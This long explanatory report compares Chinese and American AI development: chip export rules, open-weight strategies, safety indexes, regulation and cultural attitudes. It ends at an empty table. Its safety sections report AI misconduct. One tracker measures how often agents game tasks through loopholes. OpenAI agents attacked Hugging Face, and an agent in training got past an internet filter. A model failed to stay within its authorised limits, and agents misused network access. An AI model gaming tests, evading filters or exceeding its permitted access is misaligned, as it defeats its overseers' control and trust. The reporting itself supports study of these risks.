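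Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that rented capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The institute forecast that this share would reach nearly a third by the end of 2027, with another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

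On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at this rented capacity. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Brookings describes American companies building clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, so 750 is less than 1% of even the smallest of these. The rule can also cover chips that a data centre already has, if it starts renting them to Chinese customers.

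Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that American officials will consider licence applications under the rule case by case, and that existing operators have 90 days to get a licence. The rule's effect will also depend on enforcement. Business Standard reports a former OpenAI researcher's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars companies from exporting to China. If the claim is true, these laboratories are less short of chips than they appear.

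A shortage makes a laboratory that wants AGI behave much like one that prefers applications. Neither can afford the largest training runs, so both build small, efficient models. Both look for customers, one to pay for research and the other because customers are the point. Probability theory shows why such behaviour tells an outsider so little. How far an observation should change anyone's mind depends on the ratio

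P(observation | wants AGI but lacks chips) / P(observation | prefers applications).

If nine in ten laboratories would release efficient models whether or not they pursue general AI, the likelihood ratio is 1 and such a release should not change anyone's opinion about which kind of laboratory made it. Only observations that are more likely from one kind of laboratory than the other are useful.

| What happens | A laboratory that wants AGI | A laboratory that prefers applications |
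|---|---|---|
| It gets many more chips | Runs larger training runs and more experiments | Serves more customers |
| It loses chips | Limits its service to protect research | Cuts research to protect its service |
| It could earn money from work unrelated to research | Often turns it down | Usually accepts |
| Its AI agents improve | Uses them to design better models | Uses them to build products |

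DeepSeek fits the middle column fairly well, since Liang has put research ahead of revenue. The Shanghai institute does too, because its agents searched for new model designs. MiniMax's 80% figure could fit either column, since a company might want cheaper programming whether or not it was pursuing AGI.

The November rule could provide a better test. If Chinese companies lose access to overseas chips, outsiders can watch whether they ration their chatbots or postpone their next models. Putting the next model first would not prove that a company is pursuing general AI, because a purely commercial company may do the same if it expects customers to leave for a better model. The rule also exempts recommendation systems like those that online shops and social media companies use, so it will push Chinese companies further towards applications, whatever they prefer.

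A target date for AGI, or an order giving most of the country's best chips to one or two laboratories, would be strong evidence that a government was racing to build AGI. The plans described above contain neither. DigiChina's contributors describe efforts to spread scarce computing power efficiently. One contributor, Kendra Schaefer, says the government wants to pool computing power in a national network and move organisations onto shared cloud services.

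### Why Chinese companies publish their models

The motives for releasing open-weight models are just as hard to separate. One explanation is that the laboratories believe in openness. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that Liang told investors DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open, and that this was compatible with making money.

In *Two Loops*, a paper for the same congressional commission, Luong (2026) emphasises commercial and industrial strategy. Free or cheap models attract users, who adapt and improve them, and the improvements attract more users. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, so it can profit when people use a model it gives away.

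The third account is that openness is a response to restrictions. Sun argues that when computing power is scarce, it makes sense for a company to give its model away and compete on efficiency. Anyone who downloads the model runs it on their own chips, so a Chinese developer can gain users it could not serve itself. The government also encourages open-source work. Under AI Plus, for example, universities may give students course credit for it.

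These motives should lead to different behaviour when conditions change. A company that believes in openness should keep publishing its models even when it could charge for a leading one. A company that publishes for commercial reasons should stop when selling access pays better, and one that publishes because it is short of chips should stop when it has enough. If Chinese developers have stopped releasing their most advanced models openly, as WIRED's source said, then a belief in openness alone does not explain their behaviour. Martin Chorzempa, another DigiChina contributor, notes that the five-year plan leaves companies such as Alibaba free to become more closed. American policy could also affect their decisions. According to Business Standard, Chinese developers fear that Washington will restrict their open models.

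These companies' openness is also evidence of what they expect from AGI. A founder who expected the first company to build AGI to gain a decisive advantage would have a strong reason to keep his best models secret. Liang says he wants AGI and will probably keep publishing. Either he does not expect AGI to give its first owner that advantage, or he expects to change his policy before it arrives.

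## Safety practice and regulation

The leading American AI companies publish far more than Chinese ones about how dangerous their models might be, and some people cite this as evidence that China is careless about AI. Others point out that the Chinese government controls what chatbots may tell the public more strictly than any Western government does, and argue from this that China is careful.

### How the companies score

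The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of companies. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence available up to 3 June 2026. Most of the evidence came from published documents such as model cards, in which a company describes a model's abilities and the tests it ran. The institute also sent each company a questionnaire. Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

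The table gives the overall grades and scores, along with the grades for four of the six areas the panel assessed. A score of 4.0 is an A.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind (US/UK) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
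| Meta (US) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI (US) | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

Risk assessment includes tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone make a weapon. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangers it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. None of the three Chinese companies has published a full framework. The panel thought the companies' grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and called leaving everything to the government "complete passivity" as a strategy for very advanced AI.

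Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the July conference in Shanghai, also found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. Several people there argued that American chip restrictions leave these laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. The restrictions may have that effect, but tests usually need much less computing power than training, and publishing a safety framework needs none.

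One objection to the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is that it rewards Western forms of disclosure. Its indicators include signing the EU's code of practice and taking part in a reporting process run by the G7, which China does not belong to. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's own questionnaire and endorsing its petition on superintelligence. Six of the seven graders work in North America or Europe, and the seventh, Zeng Yi, works in China. A Chinese company that showed its test results to a regulator but published nothing would score badly.

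The objection explains only part of the gap. Most of those indicators fall under information sharing, where Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D, better than their F for risk assessment. Mistral, which is based in the EU, came last. But the panel also had to judge risk assessment mainly from published evidence, so it could not always tell whether a company had run no tests or had kept them private.

### What companies disclose and how their models behave

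The American research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the firm found results for 31 of them, and only nine had results available by launch. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier text model that covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

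The 3.6% figure is misleadingly low because SemiAnalysis did not count a main model's result towards its smaller versions, as Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains. A company that releases many sizes of one model therefore gets a low percentage. Counting companies instead, a 2025 Concordia AI report found that three of 13 leading Chinese developers (23%) had published specific safety results. But none had published any on loss of control or on chemical and biological weapons, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments that included hiring safety teams and testing their models against attack.

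SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies, whose disclosure is also patchy. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) describes a transparency index by researchers at Stanford and other American universities. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed their criteria. The American company xAI scored 14, and DeepSeek and Meta also did poorly.

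Tests by outsiders don't depend on what companies disclose, because anyone with access to a model can run them. The American start-up Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheat by exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's best models. Models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but so were open-weight models from the American chipmaker Nvidia, and a Google model cheated 62.8% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic did much better than nearly all the other companies, including the other American ones.

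Chinese institutions also run tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, invites companies to register for safety evaluations, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT added frontier risks to its benchmark in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*. Concordia AI also tests models, and its first report of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating.

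### Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

American companies stopped or delayed work several times in 2026, mostly after their own systems misbehaved. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

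On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training of its most capable models and any testing or use of them with tools. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November.

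The US government caused other delays. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release in June. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners because the government had asked for time to assess it.

These cases show that American laboratories will make some sacrifices when something goes wrong, but not that they would stop before an accident, or for long. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Some of the weakened promises depend on what competitors do.

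No Chinese laboratory has publicly announced a comparable pause in training. The closest parallel is Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3, a model nearly as good at hacking as leading American ones. When Z.ai released it in August, the company delayed publishing the weights and gave only vetted security partners access to the most sensitive features. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). A delay gives defenders time to fix weaknesses, but it does not make the model safe. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified GLM-5.3 once its weights were public (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

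Outsiders might not hear about a pause in China, or about the accident that caused it. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese companies must report serious cyber incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public. No comprehensive American federal law requires public disclosure either. Chinese technical papers describe agents that misused network access and sometimes crashed a company's own systems, but none describes an attack on an outside company. Z.ai published a list of software weaknesses that GLM-5.3 had found, but later took it down and said that future findings would go through state databases.

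### Counting safety papers

Chinese research on frontier AI safety has grown quickly. Concordia AI's 2025 report put the output of Chinese institutions at 26 papers a month, up from 11 a year earlier. New topics included detecting deception by AI and aligning systems more capable than people.

The size of the increase depends on the baseline. Concordia AI's 2024 report counted nearly 15 papers a month over the six months before its publication. The rise to 26 is about 73% from a baseline of 15, but 136% from a baseline of 11. The two baselines probably cover different periods, so both could be right.

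These counts disprove the claim that nobody in China works on the problem, but they are much weaker evidence of how worried Chinese researchers are. Academics also publish to win jobs and grants, and the total number of AI papers has been growing. The counts also don't show whether Chinese companies use the research. A comparison of effort in China and the United States would need to use the same definition of a safety paper for both countries and divide the number of safety papers in each by its total number of AI papers.

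### How a model reaches the public in China

China's binding rules for chatbots come mainly from the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services. Poe Zhao, a Chinese technology analyst, explains how they work in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. In outline, a company goes through these steps:

1. It decides whether to offer its model as a service to the public in mainland China. This is what brings it under the rules.
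2. Before launch, it may have to carry out a security assessment and file the service with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.
3. The regulator can inspect the training data, the way people labelled it, and the algorithms.
4. After launch, the company must control illegal content, protect users and label what the AI generates.

The assessment is largely about content. Under a 2024 technical standard, for example, a model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. Many such questions are political, and the *Digital Rights Report* (2026) from HRIC, a human rights organisation, cites a finding that political requirements in these standards are increasing.

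Companies take binding rules seriously. In July 2026, new rules on humanlike chatbots began to require a security assessment from any platform whose chatbots had more than 100,000 monthly users. Before the deadline, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all shut down the feature that let users create their own AI companions, according to *AI Under Heaven—01*.

Most of the duties in these rules apply only once a laboratory offers a public service, which leaves a gap for frontier risk. A laboratory could train a very capable model and use it only for its own research, and the model could escape control during training or internal use, before those duties applied.

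### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese regulators address loss of control mainly in guidance. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which created no legal duties, appeared in September 2025 under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration. Its drafters included experts from government bodies, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework reflected growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, and that it added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The framework matched specific risks with technical countermeasures and called for a national system of AI safety assessment.

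Version 3.0, published on 14 September 2026, is more specific. It covers models that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities, improve themselves or take resources without permission. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, describes Version 3.0's rules for AI agents. Each agent should have its own identity and only the access it needs, and a person should approve its riskiest actions. But Version 3.0 also classes "cognitive warfare" and even foreign export controls as AI risks, the latter because they can cut off supplies. When Chinese officials say they take AI safety seriously, they may therefore mean many risks besides loss of control.

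The new version asks developers to check safety during training. But Zhao points out that it gives independent evaluators no legal right to continuing access, and SemiAnalysis found no mandatory duties that depend on a model's capabilities.

Other evidence on how much priority the government gives to these risks is mixed. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a LessWrong post, infers from this that officials think AI could soon cause mass casualties, but the list doesn't show that, since "AI security incident" could also mean a data leak. A large state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI could escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon (*AI Safety in China #24*). The AI clause that legislators added to the Cybersecurity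 Law created no new legal requirements (*AI Safety in China #23*).

The standards committee that publishes the framework has since set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The committee's priorities for 2026 include both agent safety and the security of humanlike chatbots (*AI Safety in China #26*).

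Guidance may still lead to law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the Cyberspace Administration has become cautious about new binding rules and uses yearly updates to the framework to keep its influence. If so, the framework is a better guide to what Chinese regulators may require later than to what companies must do now.

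### CnAISDA's role

After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes that test frontier models. According to Singer and colleagues, a group of internationally connected Chinese experts wanted a counterpart that could join the same conversations. The group launched CnAISDA in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit, though MIRI dates its founding to June 2025. CnAISDA's leading figures include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

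The association's main purpose is to represent China abroad and advise the government. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it was set up to test models itself, though members such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory do test them. Its network structure spared the government from choosing one institution over the others but left the association's authority unclear. Its leaders credibly claim official support, but its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. In *AI Safety in China #19*, Concordia AI raised similar doubts about the association's domestic mandate, links to the government and ability to test models.

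In July 2025 CnAISDA hosted the first full session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction (Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*). This suggests that CnAISDA can bring such warnings to an official audience in China. But a foreign institute could not assume that an agreement with CnAISDA would bind Chinese companies.

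### European and American rules

The EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, impose stricter duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. China's binding rules apply to services offered to the public, regardless of how much computing power was used to train the model.

| Rules | When they apply | Main duties | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | The company offers a service to the public | Security assessment, filing, content control | Binding |
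| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The company places a model on the EU market; stricter duties normally start above 10²⁵ training operations | Documentation for all; risk tests, safeguards and incident reports for the largest | Binding |
| California's SB 53 | Training takes more than 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, safety reports, incident reports | Binding |
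| White House accord | A company signs | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | Voluntary |

New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims to SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described it as a way for companies to police themselves.

None of these rules requires a licence to train a frontier model. Amodei's proposal, described earlier, would go further than they do by giving outside evaluators employee-level access while a model is still in training. Detailed rules also don't guarantee good safety practice. Mistral came last in the safety index even though it is based in the EU, which has the most detailed law. However, the index's panel stopped collecting evidence two months before the EU could start fining developers of general-purpose models.

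### Does content regulation reduce catastrophic risk?

Strict control of chatbots could reduce catastrophic risk in two ways. A model trained to refuse political questions can also be trained to refuse questions about nerve gas, and a company that must filter its service already has the staff and software for it. The index grades are consistent with this, since Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms but failed on risk assessment. Regulation also gives the Chinese state practice in stopping a product quickly, as the companion chatbots showed, so officials would already have a regulator in place if they decided that a model was too dangerous to release.

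Neither effect addresses the most serious risks. Refusals are a weak safeguard in an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it to answer. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that Chinese officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. A model can also give acceptable answers about the Communist Party and still deceive its testers or copy itself to another computer, which a content test would not detect.

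China's current rules probably reduce some misuse of chatbots inside the country but do little to prevent people losing control of AI. That could change fairly quickly if the Cyberspace Administration added dangerous-capability tests to the security assessment and extended it to models that companies use only internally. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer says that a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on open-weight models. Based on Beijing's conduct during the COVID-19 pandemic, she expects it would then shut outsiders out rather than share what had happened.

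## Whether culture explains the differences

People in China are far more optimistic about AI than Americans, yet AI researchers educated in Asia have put the chance of a catastrophe at least as high as those educated in the West. A cultural explanation has to account for both findings. If inherited ideas about machines make the Chinese public less worried, they should do the same for Chinese researchers, unless training and work in the field override them.

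The cultural hypothesis worth testing is that people in China inherit ideas from philosophy, religion and stories that make powerful machines less frightening. On this hypothesis, the ideas should have the same effect even if Chinese incomes, institutions and progress in AI matched those of the West. If "culture" instead meant everything that differs between two countries, it would not explain any of the differences.

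### Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist ideas

Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute China Center, argues in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that three ideas shared by Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism help explain why AI has caused less panic in China.

The most important idea is that none of these traditions puts human beings at the top of the universe. Heaven, earth and humanity form one whole, and people flourish by following the laws of nature. In Buddhism, humans are one kind of sentient being among many. Daoist teaching is full of immortals, so an AI more capable than people could be another super-being. Song also points to the *I Ching*, an ancient classic in which constant change is the basic condition of the universe, which makes an uncertain future seem normal. Her last idea is self-cultivation. If people must become more ethical before they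 can build a moral AI, the main problem is human conduct.

Song's essay contains several reasons to doubt the cultural explanation. She reports that many Chinese philosophers worry about the loss of human autonomy, and that Confucians seem the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly threaten family bonds. She concedes that human-centred thinking is still common in rapidly industrialising China. AI is also not natural, so respecting nature would sometimes mean suppressing it. One reason she gives for the calm among Chinese philosophers has little to do with tradition. Many of them don't believe that machines will surpass human intelligence, and better models could change their minds.

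The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong's reading of Confucianism is close to the opposite of Song's first idea. *Dao, Harmony and Personhood* (Wong 2011) starts from the Confucian belief that a single principle, Dao, orders the universe and shows people how to live. Only people can realise its values in the world, so they "remain firmly at the centre of the universe".

Wong also explains harmony, the Confucian standard for good relationships. As in cooking or music, each element does its own job, fits with the others and does not overpower them. This standard could support welcoming AI systems that have a proper role among people, but it could equally support strict limits, since an AI that dominated people would destroy harmony. Wong thinks it may be better to speak of "many Confucianisms" than of one.

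Wong's later chapter, *Why Confucianism Matters for the Ethics of Technology*, adds that any Confucian account must include ritual. In both works he asks how a Confucian should judge technology. Philosophy alone can't establish how people in China actually feel about it.

### Technology and cosmology

*The Question Concerning Technology in China* (Hui, 2016) makes the more radical claim that peoples differ in what they understand technology to be, as well as in how they design it, and that this understanding depends on their cosmology, meaning their picture of the universe and their place in it. Hui accepts that all peoples make tools. He takes up a distinction from the French anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, for whom the invention of the wheel reflects a universal tendency, while whether a wheel has spokes depends on local circumstances.

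Hui argues that European thinking about technology grew out of Greek myth, especially the story of Prometheus, the Titan who gave humans fire and suffered for it. China had a different mythology, so technology as some European philosophers define it "never existed" there, although Chinese people had made sophisticated things for centuries. Hui uses the term "cosmotechnics" for the union of a moral and a cosmic order through making things. In an interview for the Gwangju Biennale, he gives medicine as an example. Modern Western medicine treats the body mechanistically, while traditional Chinese medicine uses the vocabulary of yin and yang and tries to restore harmony within the body.

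If Hui is right, Westerners may be more likely than Chinese people to half expect punishment for building something godlike. But he does not claim that people in China still think in the older way. He told Geert Lovink, in *For a Philosophy of Technology in China*, that the country is now "on the same technological time-axis as the West" and that its thought has lagged behind. His book tries to construct a Chinese philosophy of technology because he believes China lacks one, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese engineers think today.

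### Western religion and fiction

The cultural explanation also holds that the West has unusual reasons to fear AI. Geraci and Robinson discuss "Apocalyptic AI", the idea that writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil borrow the structure of Jewish and Christian prophecies about the end of the world. In these writers' version, people are alienated because their biological minds are slow and mortal, until they upload themselves into machines and enter a glorious new world.

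That is a story of salvation, so it explains Kurzweil's hopes better than it explains fear of a machine revolt. Religious apocalypses contain both disaster and salvation, so the tradition could produce either fear or hope. It cannot, by itself, explain why Americans are now more fearful than hopeful.

Fiction may be a better explanation. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) contrast *The Terminator* with *Sayonara*, a 2015 Japanese film in which a robot reads poems to a dying woman after a nuclear disaster. They think American stories more often place AI outside human society, as a cold machine that might dominate it. A British survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, which Brauner and colleagues summarise, tested four hopeful and four fearful stories about AI. People thought the benefits outweighed the concerns in only two of the eight, so even some of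 the hopeful stories made them uneasy.

However, Westerners also read favourable accounts of AI. Brauner and colleagues also cite a study that found three decades of New York Times coverage to be more often favourable than unfavourable. Chinese fiction is not always gentle, either. In *The AI Story Is Not Done*, Xia lists the parts an AI can play in a story, including lover, slave, devil and god, and says it may be kind, cruel or indifferent to people. Chinese audiences have also seen many American films. To show that fiction affects people's fears of AI, researchers would have to measure what people have watched and compare their fears, preferably within one country.

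### Choosing the quotations

The main objection to these arguments is that old and varied traditions can be quoted in support of almost any attitude. An extract from the essay collection *Machine Decision Is Not Final* (Big Think, 2025) responds to Song by name. The *Zhuangzi*, a founding text of Daoism, warns against "clever machines" and suggests that righteous people leave them alone. Other Chinese thinkers welcomed technology. The Mohists, an ancient school, defended artisans against the Confucian ideal of passing on old knowledge instead of creating new things. Buddhists were among the first to use printing, and now have robot monks.

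European reactions to new technology have been just as mixed. A German critic in the 19th century called early photography blasphemous because no machine could capture God's image, while other Europeans rushed to have their portraits taken. According to the introduction to *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, a collection published by Urbanomic, people inside and outside China return to the same questions in periods of technological upheaval: whether a machine belongs to the natural order, and whether it can make its own decisions.

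A poll result gives little support to a cultural explanation that would also have fit the opposite result. For example, a writer who already knows that the Chinese public is optimistic can cite the Daoist immortals to explain it. If the polls had found fear instead, the same writer could have cited the *Zhuangzi* on clever machines.

Another problem is that cultural explanations tend to treat a nation as if everyone in it thought alike. In an opinion article for Asia Times, Jan Krikke traces "Chinese calm" to Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought, and Western fear to Prometheus and *Frankenstein*. He offers no data on what people in either place believe. His example of Western anxiety is the October 2025 petition against superintelligence, which Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University also signed.

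Governments and companies may also find cultural arguments convenient. Big Think notes that claims of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese philosophy can serve business interests and geopolitical ambitions. Wong warns in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) that someone who wants to violate privacy can say the local culture does not value it. He still thinks a human rights approach to AI must take cultural values into account.

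### Control or connection

Ge and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that culture affects what people want from AI. They start from a theory in cultural psychology that distinguishes two views of the self. In the "independent" view, people stand apart from their surroundings and act on them. In the "interdependent" view, people and their surroundings shape each other. Earlier research found the independent view more common among European Americans, the interdependent view more common among Chinese people, and a mixture of both among African Americans.

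A pilot survey tested this with 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese people. Each participant chose one of seven pictures to show the ideal relationship between a person and the environment, from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences the environment). European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62.

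In the main survey, each person read about one of six future uses of AI, such as managing a home, helping a team or protecting wildlife. They rated how important it was for people to control this AI and to feel connected with it. They also chose one description of their ideal AI from each of nine pairs. One description in each pair gave the AI more of what Ge and colleagues call "capacities to influence", such as autonomy, emotions or a physical body.

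| | European Americans (127) | African Americans (105) | Chinese (116) | Variation that group accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Preferred capacities to influence (1–2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |

Ge and colleagues scored each choice in the last row as 1 or 2, so subtracting 1 from an average gives the share who chose the more active AI. About 76% of the Chinese participants wanted AI to have autonomy, compared with 28% of European Americans. For feelings and emotions, the figures were 82% and 24%.

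The difference on control is much smaller, though it is the most relevant to fears of losing control. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen European American would value control more than a randomly chosen Chinese participant about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The Chinese participants wanted a livelier AI but still wanted people to control it, with an average rating for control well above the middle of the scale.

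A general habit of agreeing with pollsters cannot explain these results, because the Chinese participants rated connection higher but control lower, and the nine pairs forced a choice. The differences also remained after Ge and colleagues controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. African Americans and European Americans share a government and a position in the AI race, yet they differed on connection by 0.52 points, more than two-fifths of the gap between European Americans and Chinese participants. The two American groups did not differ significantly on control.

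The link to the theory is the weakest point because the main survey did not measure how participants saw the self and the environment. Nobody can therefore check whether the Chinese participants with the most interdependent views were the ones who wanted connection. Ge and colleagues did find that ratings of control and connection statistically accounted for a little under half of the gap in preferred capacities. But these are all preferences about AI, and the relationships between them do not show where they came from.

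The samples are also small. The Chinese participants were nine years younger on average than the European Americans, and more of them were men. A third of the Chinese recruits and about a tenth of the European Americans failed the attention checks, but including them gave the same results. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that differences they did not measure could explain their findings.

### Other cross-cultural studies

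*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018), the best-known study in this field, used a website to ask visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, and found that countries fell into three broad clusters: Western, Eastern and Southern. People in all three generally preferred to save more lives and to save humans over animals, but the preference for saving the young over the old was weaker in the Eastern cluster.

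That could reflect Confucian respect for elders. But the Eastern cluster includes Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia as well as Japan and Taiwan, so it does not correspond to any one philosophy. The visitors also chose to take part, and they were judging how a car should behave in a crash, not how dangerous AI is.

Newer research on trust samples people more carefully. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) began with 1,100 people in nationally representative samples from ten countries. It found that making a chatbot more humanlike reliably led people to treat it as more human, but could build trust in some populations and undermine it in others. Because researchers cannot vary the country a person grew up in, a study like this can show that nationality matters but not which feature of a country is responsible.

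This problem is worst in comparisons of just two countries. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) recruited about 1,500 people to develop a measure of trust, choosing China and the United States because they differ in individualism, attitudes to hierarchy and tolerance of uncertainty. The two countries also differ in income, government and media, and a study of only two countries cannot separate the effects of these differences from those of culture.

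Some studies that cover more countries find a smaller role for culture. A 2025 survey by Wang in 20 countries, which Brauner and colleagues describe, included standard measures of national culture but found that age, gender and education were the main influences on attitudes to AI. *GAAIS-J*, a study of a Japanese attitude questionnaire, notes that later research found more similarity between cultures than early work had suggested. This is a reason for caution about the common claim that Japan accepts robots because of animism, the belief that objects have spirits.

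None of this research measures what AI researchers think about AGI. Ge and colleagues, for example, recruited members of online survey panels and asked about useful products with limited tasks. Someone can want a home assistant with feelings and still be terrified of a superintelligence. They also asked what an ideal AI would be like, not what AI companies will build. AI researchers read many of the same papers wherever they live, so national differences in the general public may be weaker among them. A survey could test this by asking researchers in both countries the same questions about control and connection, along with one about the risk of extinction.

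### Changes since 2023

Opinions about AI have changed in three years, too short a time for traditions thousands of years old to have changed with them. Some Chinese policy specialists began to worry about jobs within about a year, and official guidance on loss of control became more specific between 2025 and 2026. Inherited ideas evidently do not determine how much Chinese experts worry.

This does not rule culture out entirely. A cultural explanation predicts a stable gap between countries, which can persist while opinion shifts in both. Researchers elsewhere also seem to have become more worried after 2023. If Chinese and Western experts grew more concerned at the same rate, culture might still explain the gap between them. No one has surveyed comparable groups of Chinese and Western experts with the same questions before and after the change.

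The gap in optimism between the Chinese and American publics has barely changed since 2022. Culture could explain that, but so could any other cause that changes slowly. The gap in trust, however, has widened considerably. Culture might explain why that gap existed, but something else must have widened it.

### Optimism in other countries

If economic experience matters more than Chinese philosophy, people in other developing countries should also be optimistic about AI, whatever their traditions. Kelley and colleagues (2021), as described by Brauner and colleagues, asked more than 10,000 people in eight countries whether AI seemed exciting, useful, worrying or futuristic. The table combines results from five of those countries with more recent Ipsos findings for Indonesia and Malaysia.

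| Country | Main religious or philosophical traditions | Attitude to AI |
|---|---|---|
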